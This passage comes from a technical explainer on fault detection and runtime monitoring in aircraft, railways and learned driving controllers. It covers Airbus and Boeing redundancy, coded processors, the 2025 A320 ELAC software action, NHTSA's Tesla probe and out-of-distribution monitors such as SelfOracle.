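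Qantas flight 72 had enough redundancy, with two healthy sensors and one faulty one, but the aircraft's designers had not allowed for repeated spikes. At Fort Totten, the error model left out a signal that could look like an empty track, and the control system did not act on the redundant evidence from neighbouring sections. Redundancy and an adequate error model are both harder to achieve with cameras, because the same fog or glare can affect several cameras at once, and engineers have no equivalent of the 5 per cent rule for the errors a neural network makes in an unfamiliar scene.

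## Detecting invalid outputs in aircraft and trains

A flight control computer can receive correct sensor data and still send a wrong command to the elevator. A bit may have flipped in its memory, its processor may have a design flaw, or a programmer may have made a mistake. Checks on the inputs cannot detect these faults, so aircraft and railway engineers also check the outputs, usually by repeating the calculation.

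### A command computer and a monitoring computer

All the control surfaces on the Airbus A320, certified in 1988, respond to electrical signals from computers (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, distinguishes two requirements for such a system. It must be safe, meaning it must not output erroneous signals, and it must remain available.

Airbus divides each flight control computer into a command unit and a monitoring unit. Slides from a meeting of the French research organisation CNRS (2003) show that each unit has its own processor, memory and power supply. Both units read the sensors and the pilot's stick and calculate the order for the control surface, but only the command unit's order goes to the actuator. If the two orders differ by more than a tolerance for longer than a time limit, relays disconnect the computer from the actuator.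 Each unit also has a watchdog, a timer that the program must keep resetting, which detects when the processor has stopped working.

The tolerance is necessary because two healthy units rarely calculate the same order. If the pilot moves the stick so that the elevator order changes at 30° per second, and the units read the stick up to 10 milliseconds apart, their orders can differ by 0.3°. The tolerance might then be 0.5°, and the difference might have to exceed it for 100 milliseconds so that one disturbed reading doesn't disconnect a healthy computer.

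If the command unit fails and its order drifts away at 30° per second, the difference passes 0.5° after 17 milliseconds. The relays open 100 milliseconds later, when the error has reached 3.5°. Engineers have to show that the aircraft can withstand an error of this size for this long. A constant error of 0.4° would never raise an alarm, so the aircraft has to tolerate that too. Tighter settings would reduce both errors but cause more false alarms, and each false alarm takes a working computer out of service.

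Comparing two units doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so the whole computer has to stop when they disagree. Stopping replaces a wrong output with no output, which is safe only if something else can take over. The A320, for example, has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. The aircraft also has three spoiler computers, two of which can control the elevators if both ELACs fail.

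The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes instead of two. One lane sends commands while the other two check it. With three results, the computer can usually identify the faulty lane and continue with the others. The three computers also exchange their commands and use the median, as engineers do with sensor readings.

Both designs depend on correct inputs, which the paired channels on Qantas flight 72 did not have.

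### Dissimilar hardware and software

Two identical units protect against a random fault in one of them, but not against a design error, because both contain it. Such an error causes a common-mode failure that comes from the design rather than the surroundings. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong results for certain divisions. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Two Pentium processors would have given the same wrong result, so comparing their outputs could not have exposed the error.

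Engineers therefore use dissimilar hardware and software. The A320's ELACs came from one manufacturer and used Motorola processors, while the spoiler computers came from another and used Intel processors. The command and monitoring units also ran different programs, which gave four software packages in total. If a design flaw disables both ELACs, the spoiler computers should still work.

On the 777, the three lanes in each computer have processors from AMD, Motorola and Intel. Boeing used the same program for all three lanes but a different compiler for each. This protects against flaws in a processor or a compiler. An error in the program itself would affect every lane, so Boeing had to rely on careful development and testing to prevent such errors. The Airbus approach offers some protection against programming errors, but Airbus has to write and maintain several programs.

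A comparison between dissimilar units also needs a wider tolerance, because different processors and programs round numbers differently. The Pentium's error of 0.00008 would probably have gone undetected. Dissimilarity helps mainly when an error grows large enough to affect the aircraft.

A second channel programmed by a separate team doesn't help when the specification is wrong. If the specification gives the wrong response to a stall, two teams that follow it will write programs that agree on the wrong response. Separate teams also tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem, which reduces how much reliability a second channel adds.

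### Three fail-safe principles in rail

The European standard for safety-related railway electronics, EN 50129, allows three ways to protect against a single random hardware fault. *Travelling Virtual Balise for ETCS* (Filip, 2017) summarises them for systems at the two highest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

In **inherent fail-safety**, a single channel performs the function, and none of its credible failures is dangerous. A traditional signalling relay, for example, needs current to hold a contact closed. Gravity opens the contact when the current stops, so a broken wire turns the signal red. The principle depends on a complete list of credible failures. The track circuit at Fort Totten was also designed this way, but its designers had not allowed for an oscillation that resembled a valid signal. Such a list is practically impossible to complete for a computer, and Filip rules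 out inherent fail-safety for satellite positioning for the same reason.

**Composite fail-safety** uses at least two independent channels to perform the same function. The system compares their outputs and must quickly detect and neutralise a dangerous fault in one channel. The Airbus pair works on the same principle.

In **reactive fail-safety**, a single channel performs the function, and a separate check detects any dangerous fault and makes the system safe before the fault can do harm. Filip's example is satellite positioning, in which GPS supplies the position and EGNOS, a European service, monitors GPS and warns users of errors. A learned controller with a runtime monitor has the same structure.

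A common form of composite fail-safety is two-out-of-three voting. Three computers process the same inputs, and an order takes effect only if at least two of them produce it. If one computer disagrees, the system disconnects it and continues with the other two, which must then agree on every order. A system that started with only two computers would have to stop the trains at the first disagreement.

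Voting is simpler in rail than in flight control because many of the outputs are discrete. A set of points goes left or right and a signal is red or green, so the voter can check for an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. The voter must not fail dangerously, so engineers usually keep it simple enough to be inherently fail-safe.

### Why detection delay counts towards the hazard rate

Two channels protect a train only while both work. If a fault in one channel goes unnoticed, the other may later develop the same fault, and comparing the two will then reveal no fault. The hazard rate (the expected number of dangerous failures per hour) therefore depends on how quickly the system detects the first fault.

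Suppose each of two independent channels fails dangerously at a rate *λ* per hour, and the system needs a time *T* to detect a fault and make itself safe. One of the two fails first at a rate of 2*λ*. The probability that the other fails within the time *T* is about *λT*. The hazard rate is therefore about

2*λ* × *λT* = 2*λ*²*T*

This estimate is cautious because it counts every double fault as dangerous, even if the two wrong outputs differ. The following results are for one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours in each channel.

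| Detection delay | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00006 in a billion |
| 5 hours | 1 in a billion |
| 1 year | 1,750 in a billion |

The hardware is the same in every row, but a fault that only an annual inspection would reveal makes the system about 30 million times more dangerous than one that the next comparison reveals. This is why channels that are idle most of the time need regular tests.

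With two-out-of-three voting, any of the three channels can fail first and either of the other two can follow, so the rate of coinciding faults is 6*λ*²*T*, three times the rate for a pair. The third computer keeps the trains running after a fault but makes coinciding faults more likely.

For reactive fail-safety, Filip multiplies the fault rate of the single channel by the detection delay. He applies this to a proposal to replace some of the beacons between the rails with virtual ones, which are coordinates stored in the train's computer. The train registers a virtual beacon when its satellite position matches the coordinates. ETCS allows 0.67 dangerous failures per billion hours for this function. Filip takes a rate of one per 10 million hours for the satellite position, which is about 150 times too high. He treats the product of rate and delay as the hazard rate for a mission of one hour:

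10⁻⁷ × *T* ≤ 0.67 × 10⁻⁹

The delay *T* can then be at most 0.0067 hours, or 24 seconds.

The product is the share of time that the train spends with an undetected fault, and it becomes an hourly rate only if the mission is assumed to last one hour. A fault lasting 24 seconds could still be dangerous, because a train at 160 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. The position error therefore has to stay within a safe bound until the alarm.

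Filip also shows why trains using ordinary beacons detect faults slowly. If the train's beacon reader fails, the computer may brake only after missing two beacons in a row. With beacons 2.5 kilometres apart, that takes almost two minutes at 160 km/h and seven and a half minutes at 40 km/h. Extra test beacons would shorten the delay but would be expensive. Satellite positions arrive continuously, so Filip proposes also checking them against the odometer and a track map between beacons. These checks are also necessary because EGNOS cannot detect local problems such as reflected or counterfeit signals.

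A faulty monitor is itself a hazard. In Filip's model, the system is in a dangerous state as soon as the independent check fails, even if the satellite position is still correct, because nothing would detect the next error.

### A processor that works with coded numbers

French engineers developed the coded processor, which checks a calculation without a second computer by adding redundancy to the numbers. Forin described it in 1989, and one of its first applications was SACEM, the system that supervises train speeds on the central part of line A of the Paris RER. The coded processor is a form of reactive fail-safety, since one channel does the calculation and the code makes its faults detectable.

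In the simplest version, the computer multiplies every number by a fixed factor, such as 11. The numbers 5 and 7 become 55 and 77. Their sum is 132, which is 12 × 11 and therefore a valid code for 12. If a fault flips the last bit of the result, 132 becomes 133, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so the check fails.

Flipping any single bit in a multiple of 11 gives a number that is not a multiple of 11, because the flip changes the number by a power of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no power of two is a multiple of 11. If a fault scrambles the number completely, the result will still be a multiple of 11 about one time in 11. Practical systems use a much larger factor. With a factor of about 4 billion, a random error would go undetected about one time in 4 billion.

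Multiplication by 11 does not catch every fault. If the processor adds 5 to itself instead of adding 7, the result is 110, a valid code for the wrong answer. Subtracting instead of adding gives 22, which is also valid. Forin's scheme therefore adds a signature to each variable. With signatures of 3 and 4, the codes for 5 and 7 become 58 and 81, and the correct sum is 139. The remainder after division by 11 should be 7, the sum of the signatures.

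An old value can also look valid. To detect one, the processor adds a date to each code. The date is a number that changes with every program cycle. If the date is 1, the codes become 59 and 82, and the remainder of their sum should be 9. A different remainder indicates a fault.

| What the processor does | Result | Remainder | Expected remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two variables correctly | 59 + 82 = 141 | 9 | 9 |
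| Adds the first variable twice | 59 + 59 = 118 | 8 | 9 |
| Subtracts instead of adding | 82 − 59 = 23 | 1 | 9 |
| Uses the second variable from the previous cycle, with date 0 | 59 + 81 = 140 | 8 | 9 |

Engineers can calculate the expected remainder before the train runs, because it depends on the signatures, the date and the sequence of operations but not on the data. During operation, a small fail-safe circuit outside the processor compares the actual remainder with the expected one and cuts off the outputs if the two remainders differ.

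Forin's method slows the calculations down. Addition works almost unchanged, but multiplying 55 by 77 gives 4,235, which contains the factor 11 twice, so the processor has to remove one. Signatures complicate multiplication further. The method suits train control because the calculations are fairly simple and a decision every few tenths of a second is often enough.

The code shows that the processor executed the program correctly, but not that the program is correct. For line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers therefore combined a coded processor with the B method, which uses a mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification. Together, the proof and the code cover every step from specification to output.

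### The A320 software action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when the A320's nose dropped without a command and the plane lost about 100 feet. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

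BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that, according to preliminary US information, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably occurred during a switch from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's service report, which identified ELAC 2 as the cause.

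Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines the same day, traced the vulnerability to the ELAC B computer running software version L104. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, a software update had introduced the problem. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

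EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November. The only exception was a ferry flight of up to three legs without passengers. The fix restored the previous software version, L103+, instead of adding a new check to the vulnerable one. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026 and also permits unaffected later versions.

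None of these documents identifies the corrupted data or explains why the computer did not neutralise the error in time. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software safety engineer suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own, but he calls this a guess.

A high-energy particle can cause such errors by flipping a bit in a memory cell or a processor register. Flipping a high-order bit can turn the number 5 into 16,389. Airliners typically use memory with error-correcting codes, but these do not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. The main protection is therefore redundancy. A particle normally affects only one channel, and the other channels outvote the faulty one.

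Software can provide another layer of protection. In the Airbus A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy became corrupted, the program could detect it and restore the value from the others. This method protects only the data that engineers have identified as critical, so if they overlook critical data in a new function, it might be left unprotected.

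In the JetBlue event, four to five seconds is a long time for a comparison that should act within a fraction of a second. The comparison may have missed the fault because it did not cover the corrupted data, as Daniels suspects. Alternatively, the computer may have detected the fault, and the disturbance may have occurred during the handover to the other ELAC, which would be a flaw in the response to an alarm. The US investigation has not yet settled this.

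### When every channel computes the same wrong answer

All these methods detect computation faults, in which a computer fails to carry out a specified function. A learned controller can behave wrongly even when its computer executes the trained network perfectly, because the network may have learned the wrong function.

A network with a single neuron might order a car to brake if 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* is greater than 0.5, where *a* is an object's contrast with the background and *b* is its size in the image, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A large white trailer against a bright sky might have *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6. The result is 0.20, so the car does not brake. Three computers with different processors will all calculate 0.20, and a coded processor will confirm the arithmetic. If a flipped bit made one of the three calculate 0.84, only that computer would order braking, and the vote would reject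 its order.

The table shows how far each method reaches. It assumes that every channel runs the same trained network in the last row.

| Source of the error | Identical channels | Dissimilar hardware and programs | Coded processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in one channel | Detected | Detected | Detected, with rare exceptions |
| Design flaw in a processor | Missed | Detected if the effect exceeds the tolerance | Usually detected |
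| Programming error | Missed | Often detected | Missed |
| Wrong specification | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong learned function | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Engineers can reduce specification errors by reviewing the specification, but a network that recognises objects has no comparable document. Goodloe, in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains the difference using the term "actionable specification", meaning a requirement precise enough to determine whether a given output is right for a given input. For example, an autopilot must keep the aircraft inside a defined area, and a monitor can check that during flight. No one can define a bluebird that precisely, and the network's only specification is a large set of example images, so a monitor cannot check whether the network has recognised a bluebird correctly.

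Engineers could instead train a different network for each channel, as Airbus wrote different programs. This can help if the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images may all fail on a case missing from those images, such as a white trailer against a bright sky. Good networks can also disagree. One may output a path to the left of an obstacle and another a path to the right. Both paths may be safe, but comparing them would raise a false alarm, and averaging them would produce a path into the obstacle. Engineers have not settled how useful voting is here. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026), a set of slides on possible uses of AI in the cockpit, lists a vote as a safeguard for a virtual co-pilot, followed by a question mark.

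The older methods are still useful in a vehicle with a learned controller. Its computer is as vulnerable to flipped bits as any other, and a corrupted weight can change the network's output even when the scene stays the same. Comparing the outputs of two copies of the network would catch many of these faults, although small rounding differences between different types of processor can change a close decision and cause a false alarm. If the model generates its words or path partly at random, both copies also have to use the same random numbers.

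To detect that a network has learned the wrong function, a monitor needs a requirement that does not come from the network. Goodloe points out that such requirements sometimes exist even for learned components. Engineers know how to build conventional collision avoidance systems, so they can state what a learned version must do and check its output. In other cases, they cannot specify the component but can still specify safe behaviour for the whole system. For instance, a monitor that could not confirm that a network has recognised a trailer could still use an independent distance measurement to check whether the car can stop in time.

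## Checking the camera and sensor inputs of a learned controller

A flight control computer can reject an angle of attack of 50° because engineers know which angles are possible. In a camera image, almost any value of a single pixel is plausible, so a monitor on a learned controller has to check larger patterns. It can check whether the camera delivers a usable picture, whether the vehicle is in conditions the controller can handle, and whether the image resembles the training data.

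### Frozen, blocked, dazzled and blurred cameras

The simplest checks calculate one number from the image and compare it with a limit.

A camera system can keep delivering its last image after the sensor has stopped. This image may look normal, so the monitor has to compare consecutive frames. Electronic noise usually changes some pixels even when the car is standing at a red light, so several identical frames in a row almost certainly mean a fault. A frame counter also helps, but only if the camera itself sets it, because a computer further along the chain would give the same frozen image a new number each time.

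Mud on the lens hides the same part of every image. The monitor can detect it by dividing the image into squares and looking for ones that barely change while the car is moving. Engineers have to exclude the bonnet, which never changes, and a clear sky or a lorry ahead at a constant distance can still cause false alarms. Waiting longer before raising an alarm reduces these but delays detection, and at 50 km/h the car travels 69 metres in five seconds.

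Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, which erases detail. The monitor can count these pixels, but their position matters as much as their number, because a low sun may affect only 2 per cent of the image and still hide the traffic light. The car can also calculate the sun's position from its location, heading and the time, which gives a warning that does not depend on the camera.

Blur weakens the edges in an image. A row of pixels across a sharp edge might have brightness values of 50, 50, 50, 200, 200 and 200. If the lens is out of focus, the values might become 50, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 200. A common measure of sharpness adds the two neighbours of each pixel, subtracts twice the pixel itself, and averages the squares of the results. For the four inner pixels, the results are 0, 150, −150 and 0 for the sharp edge, and 50, 0, 0 and −50 for the blurred edge. The average of the squares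 falls from 11,250 to 1,250, so a threshold between these values would distinguish the two edges.

But a plain grey wall and a road in fog also have few edges, so the number alone does not show whether the lens, the air or the scene is responsible. A second sensor can help. Rahman and colleagues describe a monitor that finds the road's edges with lidar, a laser scanner, and compares them with the area a camera network marked as road. A large difference indicates a problem in one of the two, though heavy fog can degrade both.

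### Learning which conditions cause errors

A controller can perform badly in some conditions even when the camera picture is clear. A car can measure some conditions directly, such as rain and light, and compare them with its operating domain. Engineers first have to know which conditions cause errors. One way to find out is to record where a model fails and train a second model to predict those failures.

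Rahman and colleagues review several versions of this idea published up to 2021. Hecker and colleagues trained a model to use front-camera images to predict whether current conditions were safe or hazardous for a network that chose speed and steering. Gurau and colleagues recorded how well a robot's pedestrian detector had worked at each place, then used those records to allow or refuse autonomous operation there on later visits. The model that predicts failures is often a neural network as well, so it may predict a failure without indicating the cause.

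Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used readable rules instead. They ran a publicly available object detector on 8,753 street images and noted where it made errors. For each image, they recorded the weather, the type of road, the time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness, and whether the image was blurred or low in contrast. Their algorithm then sorted these descriptions into groups, each with a typical example called a prototype. An image with conditions *o* belongs to the group with prototype *p* to the degree

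*μ* = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖² / *σ*²)

where ‖*o* − *p*‖ is the distance between the two descriptions and *σ* measures how widely the group is spread. The degree is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of *σ* and 0.2 at twice that distance. Because an image can partly belong to several groups, the method is called fuzzy. Each group has a rule that predicts from the conditions whether the detector will make an error.

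The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to errors. The prototype of one was a dark city street on a clear night, and the prototype of the other was an overcast city street in daytime. A snowy street in daytime was the prototype of a reliable group. The team wrote the results up as an operating domain that excludes the two unreliable groups, in a form that an engineer can read and dispute.

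They then tested the rules as a runtime monitor on images the algorithm had not seen, using only the 87 per cent that fell within this domain. They calculated a safety gain, a residual hazard and an availability cost, which under their definitions are the errors caught, the errors missed and the false alarms, each as a share of all images. They first counted every detector error, and then only those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. They compared the rules with a monitor that raises alarms at random.

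| Monitor | Errors counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | All | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Neural network | All | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Decision tree | All | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Random | All | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | Hazardous only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | Hazardous only | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.9% |
| Decision tree | Hazardous only | 0.1% | 0.4% | 39.6% |
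| Random | Hazardous only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor had by far the lowest availability cost, but it caught only about 4 per cent of the errors and none of the hazardous ones. In the test on hazardous errors it was therefore worse than having no monitor, which would have had the same safety gain without false alarms. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that the monitor increased safety more than its competitors did. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the operating domain, which had already excluded the worst conditions. This explanation is plausible for the hazardous errors, which occurred in only about 11 images. It does not explain the low gain in the first test, because the detector still made errors in about 40 per cent of the images inside the domain.

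Small differences in the table mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but in the first test the totals range from 40 to 47 per cent. Human annotators also supplied the descriptions of weather, road and time of day. A car would have to get these from sensors or another model, which would add errors. The study provides better support for using the rules to define an operating domain than for using them to raise alarms.

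### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A very large number of Tesla cars have a monitor for poor visibility, called the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced it through a software update in mid-2021, when the company began to remove radar from its driver-assistance system. Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio, and that humans also drive with eyes and a brain. However, a monitor that relies only on cameras has no independent sensor to check them against.

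The defect NHTSA alleges is that the monitor fails, in reduced visibility, to detect that the system is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. The main steps in the case so far are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD is involved in a fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to the monitor |
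| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes |
| April 2025 | Tesla says publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates degradation from glare |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA, now counting nine crashes, begins an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed information request |
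| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answer is due |

The nine crashes caused one death and one injury, and in those that NHTSA reviewed, the alerts came too late or not at all. Tesla later updated the software, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, almost two years after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when the company had released it or which cars had it. NHTSA is therefore concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

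The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents. Its opening documents list no consumer complaints, so the case depends heavily on crash reports from Tesla.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for data that anyone assessing a monitor would need. For two versions of Tesla's monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asks how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used for training and testing. It also asks for the alarm threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct silences, from which an engineer can calculate the error rates. Based on the request, both versions appear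 to be trained classifiers, which can themselves fail on unfamiliar images.

Tesla must also tell NHTSA how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and disengagement. It must name any conditions that the system cannot recognise. For conditions that vary in severity, such as fog, NHTSA asks how far the sensors can still detect and classify objects. A driver needs to know whether the sensors can detect objects far enough ahead for the car to stop, and cannot learn this from a general label such as "degraded".

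NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but a driver who is looking away can easily miss it when it is justified. NHTSA has not claimed that this change caused any of the crashes.

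Two further requests concern what Tesla knew and what it told customers. The company had already submitted an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA now wants all related emails, tests and safety assessments. It considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements matter when a monitor often misses poor visibility, because the driver is then the only remaining safeguard.

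As of early October 2026, there was no sign that Tesla had answered publicly or that NHTSA had taken a further step. Tesla may have answered privately, since companies can ask for their replies to be kept confidential. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in March, and that the engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall.

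### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Engineers can collect examples of predictable problems such as fog, glare and dust, but not of everything a car might meet. Out-of-distribution scores avoid this difficulty because they need only ordinary training images, and measure how far a new image differs from them.

One type of score uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The code is too short to hold every detail, so during training the network learns to preserve the patterns that are common in its training images. It should therefore rebuild a familiar road well and an unfamiliar scene badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x′*:

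*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x*₍c,i,j₎ − *x′*₍c,i,j₎)²

Here *W* and *H* are the width and height in pixels, *C* is the number of colour channels, and the sum covers every pixel in every channel. Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8, the error is 0.00125. If it returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the error is 0.035, which is 28 times as large.

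The other type of score measures distance in feature space. A network trained to recognise objects converts each image into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), that describes its content more compactly than the pixels do. The monitor stores these lists for the training images and calculates the average distance from a new image to its *k* nearest neighbours among them:

*s*(*x*) = (1 / *k*) Σ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)‖

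Storing and searching a large training set takes memory and time. A cheaper alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, needs only the mean *m* of the training features and their covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *m*)]

If two independent features have a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image with the features (10, 0) has a distance of 10, while one with the features (0, 10) has a distance of 1, because the second feature often varies by that much in the training data. The formula works best when the training images form a single cluster. If they form two clusters, such as city streets and motorways, the mean lies between them, and an unusual image near the mean would have a small distance and so be treated as familiar.

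### How SelfOracle works and what it found

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an early and influential monitor based on reconstruction error, built for simulated cars that steer by camera. The team drove ten laps on each of three tracks in good conditions and trained autoencoders on the images. SelfOracle needs no access to the steering network, so engineers can add it without changing the controller.

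To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. For one autoencoder, the curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. A threshold of 0.056 gives false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases, and a threshold of 0.065 gives them in 1 per cent. Engineers set the threshold in RAIM the same way, from the behaviour of healthy measurements. RAIM can also calculate how large a position error might pass the test, whereas SelfOracle has no such bound on steering errors. In operation, SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

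The team tested SelfOracle with three steering networks in 72 simulations. They gradually introduced darkness, rain, snow and fog, alone or in combination, until the cars crashed or left the road. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table compares SelfOracle's two best autoencoders with the team's own version of DeepRoad, an earlier monitor that uses distance in feature space.

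| Monitor | Intended false-alarm rate | Dangerous windows caught, of 526 | Precision | False-alarm rate, changed conditions | False-alarm rate, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 405 (77%) | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 294 (56%) | 32% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 381 (72%) | 30% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 314 (60%) | 34% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
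| DeepRoad | 5% | 172 (33%) | 12% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a 77 per cent detection rate together with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but the detailed results do not support this combination. At the setting that caught 77 per cent of dangerous windows, the monitor raised false alarms in 4.6 per cent of normal windows, or about 50 per hour of good weather with three-second windows. The stricter setting reduces this to two or three per hour but misses 44 per cent of the dangerous windows.

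The team also reports that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy. They caution that this may be partly because the bad weather in the test built up smoothly and was often visible well before the crash. A sudden hazard, such as a child running into the road, would not be visible so far ahead.

DeepRoad's developers had not released their code, so the SelfOracle study tested a new version, which reduced each image to only three numbers and compared it with 3,000 training images. A fuller description of each image might have worked better, so DeepRoad's poor result does not show that distance in feature space is generally inferior.

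The choice of threshold also affected the results. A fifth type of reconstructor, which predicted each frame from the preceding ones, ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder. But at the 5 per cent setting, it detected only 10 per cent of the dangerous windows and raised no false alarms in normal conditions. Its threshold was evidently too high, although the team had set it by the same method.

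*DeepGuard* (2021) kept the same pixel-by-pixel formula and the assumption that the error rises in unexpected driving conditions. SelfOracle did much worse when Yu and colleagues tried it on Alpamayo 1.5, where it caught at most three of the nine unsafe paths. The tasks differ greatly. The early steering networks only had to stay on the track, and experimenters made them fail by changing the light and weather, which alters the whole image. Alpamayo has to deal with other road users, and it can plan an unsafe path around them in clear weather.

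### Unfamiliar input and failure are different things

A safety engineer wants to know whether the controller will fail, but an unfamiliarity score only measures how unusual an image is. Although networks tend to perform worse on unusual images, a controller can handle an unusual image correctly or fail on an ordinary one.

SelfOracle's false alarms in changed weather show that unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. The variational autoencoder raised 1,027 of them at the 5 per cent setting. The steering network and the monitor had both been trained in good conditions, so rain and dusk were new to them. The monitor often correctly flagged an image as unusual, but the steering network handled the change and the car stayed on the road. The false-alarm rate was therefore more than twice as high as in normal conditions.

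In the fuzzy monitor's data, however, one of the two groups that Salvi and colleagues linked to detector errors had an ordinary scene as its prototype, an overcast city street in daytime. That image was about six times as bright as the night-time prototype. The detector could miss a car in such a scene even if the image passed every check for darkness and resembled thousands of training images.

One reason for this mismatch is that reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, regardless of how much it matters for driving. The steering networks in the SelfOracle study received images of 200 by 66 pixels, in which a distant pedestrian might cover 75 pixels, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Even if the autoencoder rebuilt each of these pixels with an error of 0.5, the average squared error would rise by only 0.0014 from its normal average of 0.038, staying well below the 5 per cent threshold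 of 0.056. A harmless change in the light that left every pixel wrong by 0.15 would add about 0.0225 and trigger an alarm.

Measuring distance in feature space can reduce this problem, because features describe objects and textures instead of single pixels. But this distance still compares the new image only with other images. If the controller learned from many images of cyclists to pass them too closely, a new image of a cyclist would be near those training images, and the score would be low each time the car repeated the mistake.

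## Reading the controller's internal signals and uncertainty

An input monitor checks only what goes into the controller. A monitor with access to the network can also compare the network's internal activity with its activity during training. Other monitors measure how much several networks disagree, or how much a controller's plan changes from one moment to the next. Most of these methods need the supplier's cooperation, because a sealed controller outputs only its commands.

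### Recording which neurons are active

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its result would otherwise be negative, so engineers can describe it as either on or off. Neurons in the last few layers tend to respond to high-level features, such as the shape of a sign.

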